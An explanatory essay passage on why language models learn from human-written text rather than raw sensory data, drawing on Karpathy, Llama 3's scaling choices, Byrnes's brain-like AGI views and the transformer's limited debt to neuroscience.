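Language models learn mostly from text written by people, which contains explanations, arguments and solutions that people had already worked out. A short program's success in learning from this text isn't evidence that an equally short one could acquire the same abilities from a camera and a microphone. Children also learn from other people, but the first humans had no books, and their descendants produced the knowledge in the text.

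A project Karpathy worked on at OpenAI illustrates the advantage of starting from text. The program was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, guided only by rewards for success. It succeeded by chance too rarely to learn much, and Karpathy now thinks the project came far too early. Developers today train such agents from a language model that can already interpret the page. Turing had made a similar complaint about teaching by rewards and punishments. Go programs could learn without human games because they could play millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner.

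The two short specifications also came from different kinds of search. Evolution tested genomes by the success of whole animals, while researchers tested programs and kept the ideas that worked. Such a search can take a lot of work and produce a tiny result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose the size of its largest model by training networks with between 40 million and 16 billion weights and extrapolating from the results. Meta settled on 405 billion weights in 126 layers, settings that take up a few bytes in the program.

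### Trained models in 2026

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that coding agents had been little help with nanochat because they kept trying to replace his unusual code with standard code. He expected truly capable agents to take about a decade. In June 2026, he wrote of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap", and that people could ask for anything from a small custom application to a giant research project. Willison quotes the remarks in *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*. The strongest models of December 2026 also prove theorems that mathematicians had not proved, so they can do more than repeat their training text.

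Byrnes does not expect language models to become fully general. *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, a summary of his 2026 revisions, reports his view that these models still have large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects on their own. He predicts that AI researchers will eventually adopt a design like the brain's, with one system that never stops learning and a separate system of rewards. Programmers would then have to write something like the reward functions that he thinks the genome contains, and could find out how long such functions are.

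Existing AI models did not come from the reverse-engineering of the brain that Kurzweil planned. Neuroscience did influence AI. Artificial neurons began as a rough imitation of real ones, and DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games used ideas from research on memory and dopamine. But Asterisk notes that the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, "owes little to the brain". Meta's engineers kept nearly the same transformer from one version of Llama to the next and attributed most of the improvement to better data and larger scale.

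Karpathy thinks the transformer may resemble a piece of cortex, because the same design can learn from sound, video or text. If it does, engineers arrived at the resemblance by testing what worked on computers, without knowing how the cortex learns.
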